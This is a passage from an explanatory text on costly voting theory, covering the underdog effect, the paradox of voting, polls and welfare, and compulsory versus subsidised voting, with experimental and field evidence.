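| 4 and 5 (Caltech) | 30 | 60% and 72% | 62% and 64% |
| 3 and 6 (Caltech) | 30 | 51% and 52% | 51% and 52% |
| 2 and 7 (Caltech) | 30 | 45% and 40% | 49% and 36% |

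Most turnout rates are close to the predictions. If members decide independently whether to vote, at the turnout rates observed at UCLA, a group of five beats a group of four about 58 percent of the time, and a group of six beats a group of three about 75 percent of the time. The larger group would always win if everyone voted.

When costs are low, the theory predicts a reversed underdog effect for the groups of four and five, meaning that turnout is higher in the larger group. With most people voting, a member of the larger group often faces a 4–4 tie among the others and can break it, while a member of the smaller group faces a 5–3 deficit and cannot change the result. The theory predicts this effect because participants know the exact group sizes. Observed turnout was slightly higher in the larger group, but the difference was much smaller than predicted.

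These experiments are better evidence for the overall level of turnout than for the underdog effect. In the UCLA elections shown here, turnout in the smaller group was only three or four percentage points higher, hardly more than the standard error of each rate. Kuo and Wang (2013), in *The Use of Strategy Methods in Experimental Pivotal-Voting Game*, repeated the nine-person design and asked participants for the highest cost they would pay to vote. They also found an underdog effect, but turnout was significantly higher than predicted. Participants reacted strongly to earlier rounds in which a vote had been pivotal, which suggests that they learned from experience instead of calculating the odds of being pivotal.

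*Jumping on the bandwagon and off the Titanic* (Hizen, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite of an underdog effect in an experiment on two-tier elections. In these elections, each of three groups votes separately and the groups' results then decide the winner, much as states' results do in a US presidential election. One group consisted of 7 or 21 students from Osaka University, and computers cast the other two groups' votes according to the equilibrium strategy. The students knew only the probability that a member of their group would favour each candidate, so their preferences were private in the sense used here. Winning was worth 1,000 points and voting cost up to 200.

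In one setting, each of 21 students had a 35 percent chance of supporting the less popular candidate, and the winner of each group took all of that group's weight. The predicted equilibrium turnout was 37 percent for the minority and 30 percent for the majority. The students' choices instead produced turnout of 18 percent for the minority and 44 percent for the majority, which raised the majority's expected lead within the group from 1.4 votes to 4.7. Hizen and colleagues call the low minority turnout the Titanic effect and the high majority turnout a behavioural bandwagon effect. Discouragement among the minority was the stronger pattern under this winner-take-all rule. Minority turnout was significantly below the prediction in 10 of the 13 settings with a minority, while majority turnout was significantly above it in only 4.

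The two-tier rules were complicated and most of the voters were computers, which may have led the students to rely on simple cues. Their status within their own group mattered more than their status in the whole electorate, which the screen did not display. But Hizen and colleagues report that several earlier experiments also found higher turnout in the majority, including an online version of Levine and Palfrey's design with larger electorates, where people had to complete a real task to vote. They also cite an experiment in which people were more likely to vote when they believed their side would win. If real voters behave this way, voluntary turnout increases the majority's lead.

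Shareholder votes offer some evidence from outside the laboratory. *Free riders and Underdogs* estimates a model on US voting data from 2003 to 2011, separating shareholders who vote regularly from those who decide each time whether to vote. Those who decide each time vote less when they agree with most of the regular voters and more when they disagree. On average, this makes support for the minority position 21 percent higher among those who vote than among all shareholders. Yet the probability that it overturns the preference of the whole shareholder base is only 3.7 percent, because most contests are not close enough. In the model, the pattern is due to underdog behaviour, and the estimate depends on the model because nobody observes how the absent shareholders would have voted.

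### Why do so many people vote?

The theory predicts turnout well with nine voters but badly with millions. If every voter has the same cost of 0.05, it implies about 64 votes in any large electorate, whereas *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* puts turnout in US presidential elections at roughly 52 to 62 percent over the past 90 years. The economist Anthony Downs pointed out this problem in 1957, and it became known as the paradox of voting.

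Low voting costs alone don't explain high turnout. For half of an electorate of one million to vote in the coin-toss equilibrium, the cost of voting must be about 1/1,800 of the value of winning. Someone who gives up $20 worth of time to vote would have to value winning at about $35,000. Both sides would also have to expect a tie, and many elections with high turnout are not close.

One reply is that people vote out of duty. In the formula that Riker and Ordeshook developed in 1968, a person votes if P × V + D is at least G, where P is the chance of being pivotal, V the value of winning, D the satisfaction of doing one's duty and G the cost. When D exceeds G, the person votes whatever the odds. Duty can explain any level of turnout, which is a weakness because D is hard to measure except by observing who votes. The majority's chance of winning depends on how common duty is on each side. In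 the example with 600 supporters of A and 400 of B, A is nearly certain to win if half of each side votes from duty. If 30 percent of A's supporters and 50 percent of B's do, the expected votes are 180 and 200, and B wins about 85 percent of the time. With a cost of 0.05, nobody else finds it worthwhile to vote, so B keeps this advantage.

People may also vote for the sake of others. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007), in *Voting as a rational choice*, argue that for such voters the expected value of voting hardly depends on the size of the electorate, because a vote in a larger electorate is less likely to matter but affects more people if it does. The argument needs some uncertainty about p. If everyone votes and p is known to be exactly 0.6, the chance of a tie among a million people is around e^(−20,000), too small for any realistic concern for others to justify voting. If p could be anywhere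 from 0.4 to 0.8, one vote raises its side's chance of winning by about 1.25 in a million. A voter who values the expected net benefit to others at an average of 0.05 per person would then gain about 0.06 from voting, enough to cover a cost of 0.05. Evren (2012), in *Altruism and Voting*, also gets substantial turnout in arbitrarily large electorates, by assuming that some voters are altruistic and that nobody knows exactly how many altruists each side has.

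Concern for others is a less convincing explanation for voting when preferences are purely private. A vote matters only when the count is nearly tied. If turnout and stakes are the same on both sides, a near-tie means that a victory for A pleases about as many people as it disappoints, so an altruist who cares only about giving people what they want has almost nothing to gain by voting. Concern for others explains voting much better if voters believe that their side has more at stake, or that its policy would benefit even those who oppose it.

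Groups can also give their members reasons to vote. Smith, Bueno de Mesquita and LaGatta (2016), in *Group Incentives and Rational Voting*, consider a politician who promises a park to whichever precinct gives her the most votes. A single vote is much more likely to decide which precinct gets the park than who wins the election, so people may vote even when the election is one-sided. The paper describes how Chicago's Democratic Party gives more voting power on its committees to wards that have delivered more votes. In the paper's model, competition for such a prize is stable only between two groups, although any number can compete to avoid a punishment. These incentives do not depend on the election being close, so they remove the main reason for the underdog to have higher turnout. They favour the side with better prizes to offer, which may not be the side with more supporters.

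Finally, voters may overestimate their influence. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* cites a large field experiment by Gerber and colleagues (2020) in which people greatly overestimated the chance of a close result. The paper's own model assumes that people judge their influence from the turnout and margin they expect, and that they consider their vote important whenever they expect a tie, however many others vote. Under these assumptions, turnout can be high in an electorate of any size, but only when voters expect a close result.

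Suppose 10 percent of the population support B and can vote at no cost. Another 30 percent favour B and 60 percent favour A, and voting costs in both of these groups are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If everyone with a cost below one third votes, A gets the votes of 20 percent of the population. B also gets 20 percent, half of it from the supporters who vote at no cost. Turnout is 40 percent and the result is a tie. The tie can persist if people who expect it put the chance that their vote matters above one third. If more people voted, A would pull ahead, and some of them would stay at home because of the wider margin.

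In a large electorate, equilibrium turnout is close to this point but not exactly on it, so one side has a small expected lead. Both the lead and the random variation in the vote shares shrink as the electorate grows. If the lead shrinks more slowly than the variation, the side that is ahead almost surely wins. If it shrinks faster, each side wins about half the time, even when hundreds of thousands of people vote and A leads by 20 percentage points in the population.

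## Does telling voters how preferences are distributed help the majority?

In the coin-toss equilibrium, the smaller side catches up because everyone knows that it is smaller. Often people know only that opinion is divided, not which side is ahead. In theory, this ignorance helps the majority, and an accurate opinion poll would hurt it. In most experiments, however, polls have helped the majority.

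### When nobody knows which side is larger

The earlier election had an expected 1,000 people and a voting cost of 0.05. Suppose everyone now knows that one side has 60 percent support, but A and B are equally likely to be that side. Each person's own preference is then evidence about which side is larger. A-supporters make up 60 percent of the population if A is larger and 40 percent if it isn't, so an A-supporter should put the chance that A is larger at 0.6. By the same reasoning, a B-supporter should put the chance that B is larger at 0.6. Since both groups face the same odds, they vote at the same rate in the symmetric equilibrium, and the larger side keeps its 60 percent share of the expected vote.

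To find the turnout, let T be the expected total number of votes, so that the larger side expects 0.6T and the smaller side 0.4T. Let z = 2√0.24 × T. By the Poisson formula, the chance of a tie is e^(−T) I₀(z), whichever side is larger. The chance that a voter's own side is one vote behind is

- e^(−T) √(0.4/0.6) I₁(z) if that side is the larger one, which the voter believes with probability 0.6
- e^(−T) √(0.6/0.4) I₁(z) if it is the smaller one, which the voter believes with probability 0.4.

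Weighted by these beliefs, each case contributes √0.24 × e^(−T) I₁(z). People are therefore indifferent between voting and staying at home when

c = ½ e^(−T) [I₀(z) + 2√0.24 × I₁(z)].

At c = 0.05, the solution is T ≈ 24, with about 14.4 expected votes for the larger side and 9.6 for the smaller. The expected lead of 4.8 votes is about one standard deviation of the margin (√24 ≈ 4.9), so the larger side wins with probability 0.84, compared with one half in the coin-toss equilibrium.

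| Voting cost | Expected votes, larger side known | Expected votes, larger side unknown | Larger side wins, known | Larger side wins, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 8 and 8 | 6 and 4 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 32 and 32 | 14 and 10 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 0.02 | 199 and 199 | 30 and 20 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

Fewer people vote when they don't know which side is larger, because a vote expected to split 60–40 rarely ends in a near-tie. Casting another vote stops being worthwhile once 24 votes are expected, compared with 64 when the sides are evenly matched.

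People are also better off on average when they don't know how preferences are split. As in the coin-toss equilibrium, the expected payoff equals the chance that someone who stays at home gets their way. A person is on the larger side with probability 0.6, and that side wins with probability 0.84, so the expected payoff is 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.16, or about 0.57. If everybody knows the split, it is 0.5.

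Goeree and Großer's *False Consensus Voting and Welfare Reducing Polls* studies this contrast. "False consensus" is psychologists' term for people's tendency to assume that others agree with them. In the model this assumption is rational, because voters treat their own taste as a draw from the population. The resulting correlation lowers turnout, since people who expect others to share their preference have more reason to leave the voting to them. In the example, about 64 people would vote instead of 24 if each person independently had an even chance of favouring either side. A poll that reveals which side is larger raises turnout again, but by bringing out the minority.

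Taylor and Yildirim (2010), in *Public information and electoral bias*, reach the same conclusion about turnout, welfare and the majority's chances. In an earlier version (2005), they add that the majority is almost certain to win when the population is large and voting costs are small. The result depends on small costs. At a cost of 0.05, the expected number of votes is still 24 in an electorate of a million, and the larger side loses about one time in six.

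### Imperfect polls and unequal costs

These results compare complete ignorance about which side is larger with complete certainty, and most polls fall between the two. Suppose a poll makes it 80 percent likely that A is the larger side, before people take their own preference into account. At a voting cost of 0.05, the two indifference conditions give turnout of about 2.8 percent among A-supporters and 3.3 percent among B-supporters. If A is in fact larger, it wins 76 percent of the time. If B is larger, it wins 93 percent of the time, because its supporters are also more likely to vote. Overall, the larger side wins 79 percent of the time, slightly less than the 84 percent without a poll, so most of the fall in its chances occurs between 80 percent and complete certainty.

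The conclusion also depends on everyone having the same voting cost. Luxen (2020), in *Polls and Elections*, keeps the two possible splits but draws each person's cost from a smooth distribution that starts at zero. The underdog effect is then only partial, as in the previous section. In a very large electorate, the majority wins almost surely, whatever voters believe about the split.

Polls still lower the majority's chance of winning in smaller electorates. With voting costs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an expected electorate of 1,000 people, a 60 percent majority wins with probability 0.88 if nobody knows which side is larger and 0.81 if everybody does. With an expected 10,000 people, the probabilities are 0.97 and 0.93.

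Luxen concludes that Goeree and Großer's warning about polls no longer holds after a slight change to the model. This is correct for large electorates in which some people can vote at almost no cost. If voting costs everybody at least some minimum amount, the warning applies again.

### Experiments with announced majorities

Großer and Schram (2008), in *Public Opinion Polls, Voter Turnout, and Welfare*, tested the effect of polls on 288 students in Amsterdam. They divided the students into 24 electorates of 12, nearly all of which voted 100 times. Each side had between three and nine supporters, and the split changed from round to round. Voting cost one token, and winning paid three tokens more than losing. In half of the electorates, voters saw the split in a perfectly accurate poll before each vote.

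The polls increased turnout by 28 percent in electorates where anyone might change sides between rounds, and by 22 percent where half the members never did. The members with fixed loyalties voted at about the same rate with or without a poll, so the whole increase came from the others. Majority supporters voted at a higher rate than minority supporters, contrary to the theory. As a result, a majority of seven beat a minority of five significantly more often when there was a poll, but the difference was not significant for larger majorities.

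When polls announced a six–six tie, turnout rose to 49 percent in one type of electorate and 58 percent in the other. These polls were wasteful because there was no majority to protect and the extra votes mostly cancelled out.

Klor and Winter (2007), in *The Welfare Effects of Public Opinion Polls*, also found that polls in closely divided electorates raised turnout on the larger side relative to the smaller one, so the larger side won substantially more often. In lopsided electorates, the larger side also won more often after a poll, partly because members of the smaller side voted less, which saved them the cost of voting. Total welfare rose, but the minority did worse relative to the majority.

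In these experiments, participants who saw a poll knew more than the voters in Goeree and Großer's model, who learn only which side is likely to be larger. *What Makes Voters Turn Out* (Agranov, Goeree and colleagues, 2017) tested that model directly at UCLA. Its 198 participants formed 22 groups of nine, and each group held 20 elections between red and blue. A coin toss first selected one of two jars, one with two thirds red balls and the other with two thirds blue. Each participant drew a ball from the selected jar and put it back. The colour they drew was the one they preferred, and they received $2 if it won. Voting cost 25 or 50 cents. Only some groups knew which jar had been selected.

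| What the group knew | Voting cost | Predicted turnout | Observed turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jar unknown | 25 cents | 61% | 55% |
| Jar unknown | 50 cents | 21% | 43% |
| Jar known | 25 cents | Majority 70%, minority 100% | Majority 63%, minority 38% |
| Jar known | 50 cents | Majority 19%, minority 39% | Majority 52%, minority 27% |

Here "majority" means the people who preferred the jar's main colour. The theory predicts that they will vote less than the minority at either cost once voters know the jar. In fact, they voted far more than the minority, and the minority voted less than people in groups that did not know the jar.

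The jar's main colour won 74 percent of elections when the jar was unknown and 91 percent when it was known. Universal voting would be expected to produce only 86 percent, which is how often five or more of the nine people draw the main colour. Knowing the jar can therefore also help the main colour win when most people have drawn the other one. But the colour that more people had drawn also won more often when the jar was known. Its share of victories rose from 80 to 90 percent when voting cost 25 cents, and from 80 to 85 percent when it cost 50 cents.

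Average earnings, after voting costs, did not differ significantly between the groups. The theory predicts lower earnings when voters know the jar, so this result is evidence against the claim that polls reduce welfare, though it doesn't show that polls raise it.

### Why did the majority vote more?

To check whether people misjudged the odds, Agranov and colleagues asked participants before each election to predict the votes for each side, with a $10 bonus if a randomly chosen prediction was correct. In the groups with information about preferences, the predictions were fairly accurate on average. Turnout was only 22 to 29 percent among people who expected their side to lose by two or more votes, which fits the theory because their votes would probably make no difference. But people who expected their side to win easily voted about half the time. In the second half of the sessions, their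 turnout was not significantly different from that of people who expected a close result. A single vote is no more likely to matter when your side wins easily than when it loses badly, so a concern with being pivotal can't explain why expected winners voted more than expected losers.

Agranov and colleagues propose that some people simply like voting for the winner. They estimated how much each participant would have to value this to explain their choices. The estimate was zero for more than 30 percent of participants. A model with two types of people, who value voting for the winner at 11 and 50 cents, matched 78 percent of decisions, but the researchers chose those two values to fit the same decisions. They also acknowledge that the design cannot separate a wish to vote with the winner from a wish to vote with the majority.

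Großer and Schram favour another explanation, that some people consider what turnout would be best for their side as a whole and then do their part. This explanation correctly predicts higher turnout in the majority. Klor and Winter, in a later experiment that Luxen describes, instead attribute the majority's stronger response to mistaken beliefs about the chance of casting a pivotal vote. The explanations have different implications for larger elections, because mistaken beliefs might fade with experience, whereas people who like to back a winner would go on doing so. The UCLA participants showed little sign of learning over 20 elections.

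### Do people answer polls honestly?

The polls so far have been accurate by design, but respondents in a real poll may have a reason to lie. If voters trust the poll and the underdog effect works as the theory predicts, an A-supporter who claims to favour B makes A look weaker. This gives other A-supporters more reason to vote and makes B-supporters more complacent. Everyone answering honestly is therefore not an equilibrium in Luxen's model. Neither is everyone lying, because voters would read the poll in reverse. In the only equilibrium, the answers carry no information, voters ignore them, and both sides vote at the same rate, as they would without a poll.

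If a fixed share of respondents always tell the truth, the poll is informative when that share is above one half, although the others still want to mislead. Luxen also mentions an exception that Burke and Taylor (2008) found for an electorate of three with a low voting cost. When two members discover that they agree, neither leaves the voting to the other, and the third, who is in the minority, is discouraged from voting. Honest answers can then be an equilibrium, and the poll makes the group better off.

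Voters have little incentive to lie to a poll in the large elections that Luxen studies. The majority wins almost surely whatever the poll shows, so a false answer has almost no chance of changing the outcome. Even a slight dislike of lying could outweigh that incentive.

In another part of the UCLA experiment, participants did not know the jar but took a poll among themselves before voting. They could have misled each other, but only 6 percent of those who said they would vote voted for a different colour from the one they had named. They were much less reliable about whether they would vote. In the poll 82 percent said they would, and fewer than half did. Even so, the polls predicted the winner in 84 percent of the elections that did not end in a tie.

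People who named their preferred colour in the poll also seem to have earned more, averaging $1.15 per election compared with $0.98 for those who named the other one, although the second group was small and its average is imprecise. When voters are drawn to the likely winner, making one's own side look weak is a bad strategy. The jar's main colour won 83 percent of the elections with these polls, compared with 74 percent for groups without information and 91 percent for groups that knew the jar.

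### Polls in real elections

Luxen cites a 2018 survey of 133 countries, 60 percent of which banned publishing polls for some period before the vote. Goeree and Großer suggested that their result might explain such bans, but most field evidence points to a different effect from the one in their model.

Morton and colleagues (2015) found that turnout in France fell by 11 percent when exit polls came out while people were still voting, and that more of those who did vote chose the expected winner. Blais and colleagues (2006) found that polls before the 1988 Canadian election discouraged supporters of a party that looked unlikely to win. In the 1992 US presidential election, Clinton supporters who thought he would probably win were more likely to vote than other Clinton supporters, while Bush supporters who thought so were less likely to vote than other Bush supporters. A field experiment by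 Cantoni and colleagues (2019) is closer to the theory, since people were more likely to join a public protest when they believed others would stay away.

In field studies, a poll can change which side people prefer as well as whether they vote, so a larger lead on election day might reflect either. The laboratory experiments fix each person's preference, so they show more clearly that public information can increase the majority's turnout. But they show this only for groups of 9 or 12, where a single vote still has a fair chance of deciding the result.

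## Should voting be cheap, costly or compulsory?

The people who organise a vote can make it easier to take part by opening more polling stations, simplifying registration or sending out stamped return envelopes. Some governments also fine people who don't vote. In some models, making voting slightly easier doesn't help the majority, or even hurts it.

### Committed voters on both sides

In *No Midcost Democracy*, Gersbach and colleagues assume that a known share of the electorate always votes, for instance out of duty or because somebody covers the cost. These committed voters are as likely to favour A as anyone else. Everybody else faces the same voting cost c and votes only if the benefit is large enough. Suppose the electorate has 10,000 members on average, 60 percent favour A, and 1 percent are committed. On average, A then gets 60 committed votes and B gets 40, while the other 9,900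 people decide whether voting is worth the cost.

As the cost rises, fewer of these people vote. The paper distinguishes five situations:

- **All-swipe:** everybody votes.
- **Partial saturation:** all B-supporters vote, but some A-supporters stay at home.
- **Coin-toss:** some uncommitted people on each side vote, and both sides expect the same number of votes.
- **Partial absenteeism:** some uncommitted B-supporters vote, but no uncommitted A-supporters do.
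- **No-queue:** only the committed vote.

The mirror images of partial saturation and partial absenteeism can't occur. A's supporters would have to be keener to vote than B's while A is ahead, but a vote for the side that is behind is always worth more.

In the coin-toss equilibrium, each side still expects about 1/(4πc²) votes, as it would without committed voters. This number can't be smaller than A's 60 committed votes or larger than B's 4,000 supporters. It equals 60 when the cost of voting, c, is 0.036 and 4,000 when c is 0.0045, so the equilibrium exists only between these two costs. If getting one's way is worth $1,000, they correspond to $36 and $4.50, a realistic range for the cost of an hour's trip to a polling station.

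The table shows the equilibria at several costs. It treats the vote totals as Poisson numbers.

| Voting cost | Uncommitted people who vote | Expected votes for A and B | A's winning probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | All B-supporters, most A-supporters | 4,249 and 4,000 | 0.997 |
| 0.001 | All B-supporters, most A-supporters | 4,155 and 4,000 | 0.96 |
| 0.004 | All B-supporters, most A-supporters | 4,041 and 4,000 | 0.68 |
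| 0.005 | Some on each side | 3,183 and 3,183 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | Some on each side | 199 and 199 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | A few B-supporters | 60 and 48 | 0.88 |
| 0.02 | Nobody | 60 and 40 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | Nobody | 60 and 40 | 0.98 |

At a cost of 0.02 there are three equilibria, and two of them favour A, so the coin toss is a risk but not a certainty. If people expect only the committed to vote, nobody else has a reason to join them. An expectation of about 200 votes on each side is also self-fulfilling. The equilibrium with 60 votes for A and 48 for B is fragile, because each additional vote for B narrows the gap and makes voting more attractive to other B-supporters. The theory doesn't predict which equilibrium people will settle on.

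Gersbach and colleagues write that some equilibrium favourable to A exists at every cost, but their proof applies only to large enough electorates. With 10,000 people, the no-queue equilibrium requires a cost of at least 0.0059, because at lower costs a few B-supporters would want to vote to overtake A's 60 votes. At costs between 0.0045 and 0.0059, the coin toss is the only equilibrium. With 12,000 people and the same shares, no such range exists.

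The paper also counts A as the winner whenever A's expected vote is larger. This is reasonable when the expected lead is large compared with the random variation in the count, but at a cost of 0.004 A's expected lead is only 41 votes out of about 8,000, and A loses almost a third of the time. A has a 95 percent chance of winning only if the cost falls to about 0.001, well below the coin-toss range. Full turnout is unachievable in practice, because A-supporters would all vote only at a cost below 10^(−90).

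The paper therefore advises against intermediate costs and recommends making voting more expensive if an organiser can't get the cost below the range. The limits of the range depend on the size of the electorate. With a million people and the same shares, they fall to about 0.00045 and 0.0036, but the upper limit is still eight times the lower one. A larger committed share narrows the range by lowering its upper limit. With 60 percent support for A, the range disappears only if two thirds of the electorate is committed.

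An organiser would have trouble following this advice because nobody knows exactly what voting costs people relative to what they have at stake, and the dangerous range of costs depends on the size of the electorate, how it is split and the number of committed voters. The equal-votes result also assumes that everyone has the same voting cost. Gersbach and colleagues expect similar results when costs vary, but if some people's costs are close to zero, A keeps part of its lead, as in the earlier examples with varied costs.

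Costly voting is also a weaker safeguard if the minority is organised. The paper argues that the same equilibria arise when two parties decide how many of their supporters vote, with each party valuing victory at 1 and bearing a cost c for each extra vote. However, its conditions compare only small changes in turnout. Suppose c is 0.02 and only the committed vote. B's party could send 32 more supporters to the polls at a total cost of 0.64. This would raise its chance of winning from 2 percent to 85 percent, a gain worth about 0.83.

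When only committed voters turn out, they decide the result for everyone. The majority's choice still wins here because the committed voters are a fair sample of the population. If most of them favoured B, raising the cost of voting would make B win. Compulsory voting avoids this problem because the result no longer depends on who is willing to turn out, but it imposes that cost on everyone.

### When voluntary voting is better for everyone

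*Costly Voting* (Börgers, 2004) gives the best-known argument against compulsory voting. It assumes that each person is equally likely to favour either alternative and has a private voting cost. According to the summary in *Costly Voting and Inefficient Participation* (Ghosal and Lockwood, 2004), everyone is strictly better off under voluntary than compulsory voting, and even voluntary turnout is too high.

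A two-person example shows why. If neither votes, a coin toss decides and each gets their way half the time. If one votes, that person always gets their way and the other still does half the time, for an average of 0.75. If both vote, they agree half the time and toss a coin otherwise, so each gets their way with probability 0.75. The average stays the same because the second voter gains 0.25 and the first loses 0.25. If voting costs each person 0.2, both will vote, and the second vote wastes 0.2.

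The same thing happens in larger groups. If a vote for A breaks a tie, the other voters are evenly divided, so their gains and losses cancel. If the vote creates a tie, the others include one more B-voter than A-voters, so they lose more than they gain. People who stayed at home are as likely to be pleased as disappointed. On balance, each voter slightly harms the rest, and a fine for staying at home makes the problem worse.

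### When subsidies and fines help

Krasa and Polborn changed one assumption and came to the opposite conclusion. In their model, any share of people can favour A, and voters learn that share before the election, perhaps from polls. Whoever sets the voting rules must set them earlier, for many elections at once, and so can't simply declare the larger side the winner.

When the split is uneven, one person's vote can have a large net effect on the people who stay at home. In the earlier election with 600 A-supporters, 400 B-supporters and about 32 votes on each side, about 568 A-supporters and 368 B-supporters stay at home. A pivotal vote for A raises A's chance of winning by one half, so the A-supporters at home gain 284 in total and the B-supporters at home lose 184, a net gain of 100. The net loss among those who vote is at most one half. With 500 supporters on each side, the gains and losses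 at home would cancel, leaving only the small loss that Börgers identified.

A pivotal vote for B does as much harm as a pivotal vote for A does good. Encouraging people to vote therefore helps only if it brings in more A-supporters than B-supporters. Whether it does depends on how voting costs are distributed.

Suppose voting costs everyone 0.05 and the government pays each voter 0.03. The net cost is then 0.02, so about 199 people vote on each side. The payment brings in more than 300 additional voters, but they come equally from both sides, so A still wins only half the time. Voting raises each voter's chance of getting their way by 0.02 but costs 0.05, including the government's share. With about 398 voters among 1,000 people, this loss of 0.03 per voter lowers average welfare from 0.50 without the payment to 0.488. A payment above 0.05 would get everybody to vote and raise welfare to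 0.55, because A would then be almost certain to win.

Subsidies work much better when costs vary. Suppose a million people split 60 to 40 between A and B, with voting costs spread evenly from 0.05 to 0.15. Without a subsidy, only the people with the lowest costs vote, about 32 on each side, so the result is again a coin toss. A subsidy of 0.051 covers the costs of 1 percent of the population, so about 6,000 people vote for A and 4,000 for B. A is practically certain to win, and all this voting costs only 0.0005 per member of the population. Krasa and Polborn prove that in a very large electorate the best subsidy is close to the lowest voting cost, because such a subsidy draws a small but representative sample.

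Forcing everyone to vote would achieve the same result at a much higher voting cost. In this example, average welfare under compulsion is 0.6 minus an average cost of 0.1, or 0.5, the same as under the coin toss. Krasa and Polborn generalize this in the 2005 version of the paper. In large electorates where everyone has at least some minimum voting cost, compulsory voting is better than voluntary voting if the expected winning margin exceeds twice the average cost. With a 52 to 48 split, the average cost must be below 0.02.

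In smaller groups, compulsory voting can be worse than voluntary voting even when one side has a clear majority. Krasa and Polborn calculate that with 100 people and voting costs spread evenly between 0.03 and 0.06, compulsory voting becomes better only once about 57 percent favour the same side. At 60 percent, the best policy is a voting subsidy of about 0.034, under which many people still don't vote.

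If nearly everybody votes anyway, a subsidy can do little. Krasa and Polborn consider 20 people with voting costs between 0.01 and 0.05. All of them vote if the split is close to even, and a few people with high costs start to abstain when it reaches about 60–40. The most likely case is a single abstainer, whose vote could matter only by turning a 10–9 result into a 10–10 tie. That would help ten people and hurt ten, so the cost of the vote would be wasted.

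### Unequal costs and unequal stakes

The cheap subsidy works because it attracts the same proportion of each side. If one side's supporters have lower voting costs, a small subsidy can attract mostly them. Krasa and Polborn give an example with a very large electorate in which costs range from 0.01 to 0.02 for A-supporters and from 0.015 to 0.025 for B-supporters. Support for A is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent. Without a subsidy, A gets about 17 votes on average and B between 7 and 8, so A wins about 97.5 percent of the time whichever side is larger. A subsidy between 0.01 and 0.0217 is slightly worse because A then always wins. The best subsidy, about 0.0248, is close to compulsory voting, since it brings out all of A's supporters and 98 percent of B's.

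Compulsory voting can also help when the people who vote from duty are unrepresentative. Suppose 60 percent of a large population favours A, but only 45 percent of the dutiful voters do, and these voters make up 20 percent of the population. If nobody else votes, B wins and 40 percent of the population gets its preferred result. Making everyone vote raises this share to 60 percent because A wins. The gain is 0.2 per person, which justifies the extra voting as long as the average cost to the other 80 percent is below 0.25.

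These arguments for raising turnout apply to elections that the majority would often lose. In the earlier examples with voting costs spread evenly from zero, the majority was almost certain to win a large election anyway, so a subsidy would barely improve its chances.

If some people care more than others, compulsion can also do harm by counting weak preferences as heavily as strong ones. *The Benefits of Costly Voting* (Chakravarty, Kaplan and Myles, 2010) argues that a voting cost can be useful for this reason. For example, suppose two people with stakes of 1 and 0.1 are equally likely to agree or disagree. If voting is free, both vote, and their expected total payoff is 0.825. If voting costs 0.1, the person with the smaller stake stays home and the other decides, which raises the expected total to 0.95 after subtracting the cost.

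Grüner and Tröger (2018), in *Linear voting rules*, consider people who have the same prospects before learning their preferences. They study rules that give votes for one alternative more weight than votes for the other, with the weights set to maximise welfare under compulsory voting. If voting costs are small, making participation voluntary under these rules raises welfare further. This is compatible with Krasa and Polborn's result because small costs keep only a few people away.

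Krishna and Morgan showed that in large elections where voting costs start at zero, a passionate minority can beat a lukewarm majority if voting is voluntary. This cannot happen if voting is compulsory. In these elections, compulsory voting therefore suits an organiser who wants the majority to win, but not one who wants to maximise welfare.

There is another reason to encourage voting when people have different information about a question that concerns them all. Ghosal and Lockwood keep the even split of tastes but add evidence about which alternative is better for everyone. Turnout is too high if people vote according to taste, as in Börgers's model, but too low if they vote according to their evidence, because each additional vote then improves the decision for everybody. In that case, compulsory voting can make everyone better off. This holds when people decide whether to take part before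 they have seen both their tastes and their evidence, as members of an appointments committee might.

### What happened when turnout rose?

Australia made voting compulsory in federal elections in 1924, after turnout had fallen below 60 percent. Turnout has since stayed above 90 percent, although the penalty that Krasa and Polborn describe is only $15. People can avoid it by writing in with an excuse. Rewards for voting are much rarer than penalties. In 2006, Arizona voters rejected a plan to give one randomly chosen voter a million dollars.

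The Australian states adopted compulsory voting at different times between 1914 and 1941. Fowler (2013) uses these dates in *Electoral and Policy Consequences of Voter Turnout* to separate the effect of the law from other changes. Before compulsion, wealthy Australians voted far more than working-class ones. Fowler reports on the political science site Good Authority that the laws raised turnout by 24 percent. According to an earlier abstract quoted in Institutional Economics' *Turnout Matters*, the Labor Party's share of votes and seats rose as a result.

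Fowler concludes that voluntary voting does not represent the preferences of all citizens. This fits the evidence, since the people who had not been voting were disproportionately working-class and Labor gained. But the evidence is indirect, because it comes from election results and voters' social backgrounds, and nobody had surveyed the non-voters about which party they preferred.

Swiss referendums are closer than elections to the two-alternative votes in the models, because an election bundles many policies. Bechtel, Hangartner and Schmid find in *Does compulsory voting increase support for leftist policy?* that a law fining non-voters increased support for left-wing positions in referendums by up to 20 percentage points. They argue that fines lead more people with low incomes to vote.

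If newly mobilised people cast a third of all ballots, their support for the left-wing position would have to be 60 points higher than everyone else's to produce a 20-point effect. Unless compulsory voting brought in an even larger share of the voters, differences between old and new voters can hardly explain the highest estimates on their own. Some people who would have voted anyway may have changed their minds, perhaps because campaigns began to address a different audience. In that case, the shift would not show that earlier referendums had misrepresented the population.

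Higher turnout seems to have changed little in Austria, where the nine states introduced and abolished compulsory voting at different times. *Compulsory Voting, Turnout, and Government Spending*, by Hoffman, León and Lombardi, compares the states in state and national elections from 1949 to 2010. Compulsory voting with weakly enforced fines raised turnout by about 10 percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence that it changed election results, how much governments spent or what they spent it on.

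Hoffman and colleagues attribute this to the kind of people who responded. They find that the effect on turnout was larger among people with no party loyalty and little interest in or knowledge of politics. In the World Economic Forum's *The impact of compulsory voting on turnout and policy* (2016), they add that there was no prior reason to expect these people's preferences to differ from the average voter's. If their preferences were similar, voluntary elections in Austria already reflected the whole population fairly well, and the extra votes only added to the cost.

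The Austrian results would look much the same if the new voters had chosen at random. That would be less reassuring, because random votes make the count noisier even though they don't favour either side. If 50 people vote and each favours A with probability 0.6, A wins 92 percent of the time. If another 50 people then vote at random, A's chance falls to 84 percent. In a national election the added noise is tiny compared with any normal lead, so the winner would rarely change whether the new voters chose carefully or at random.

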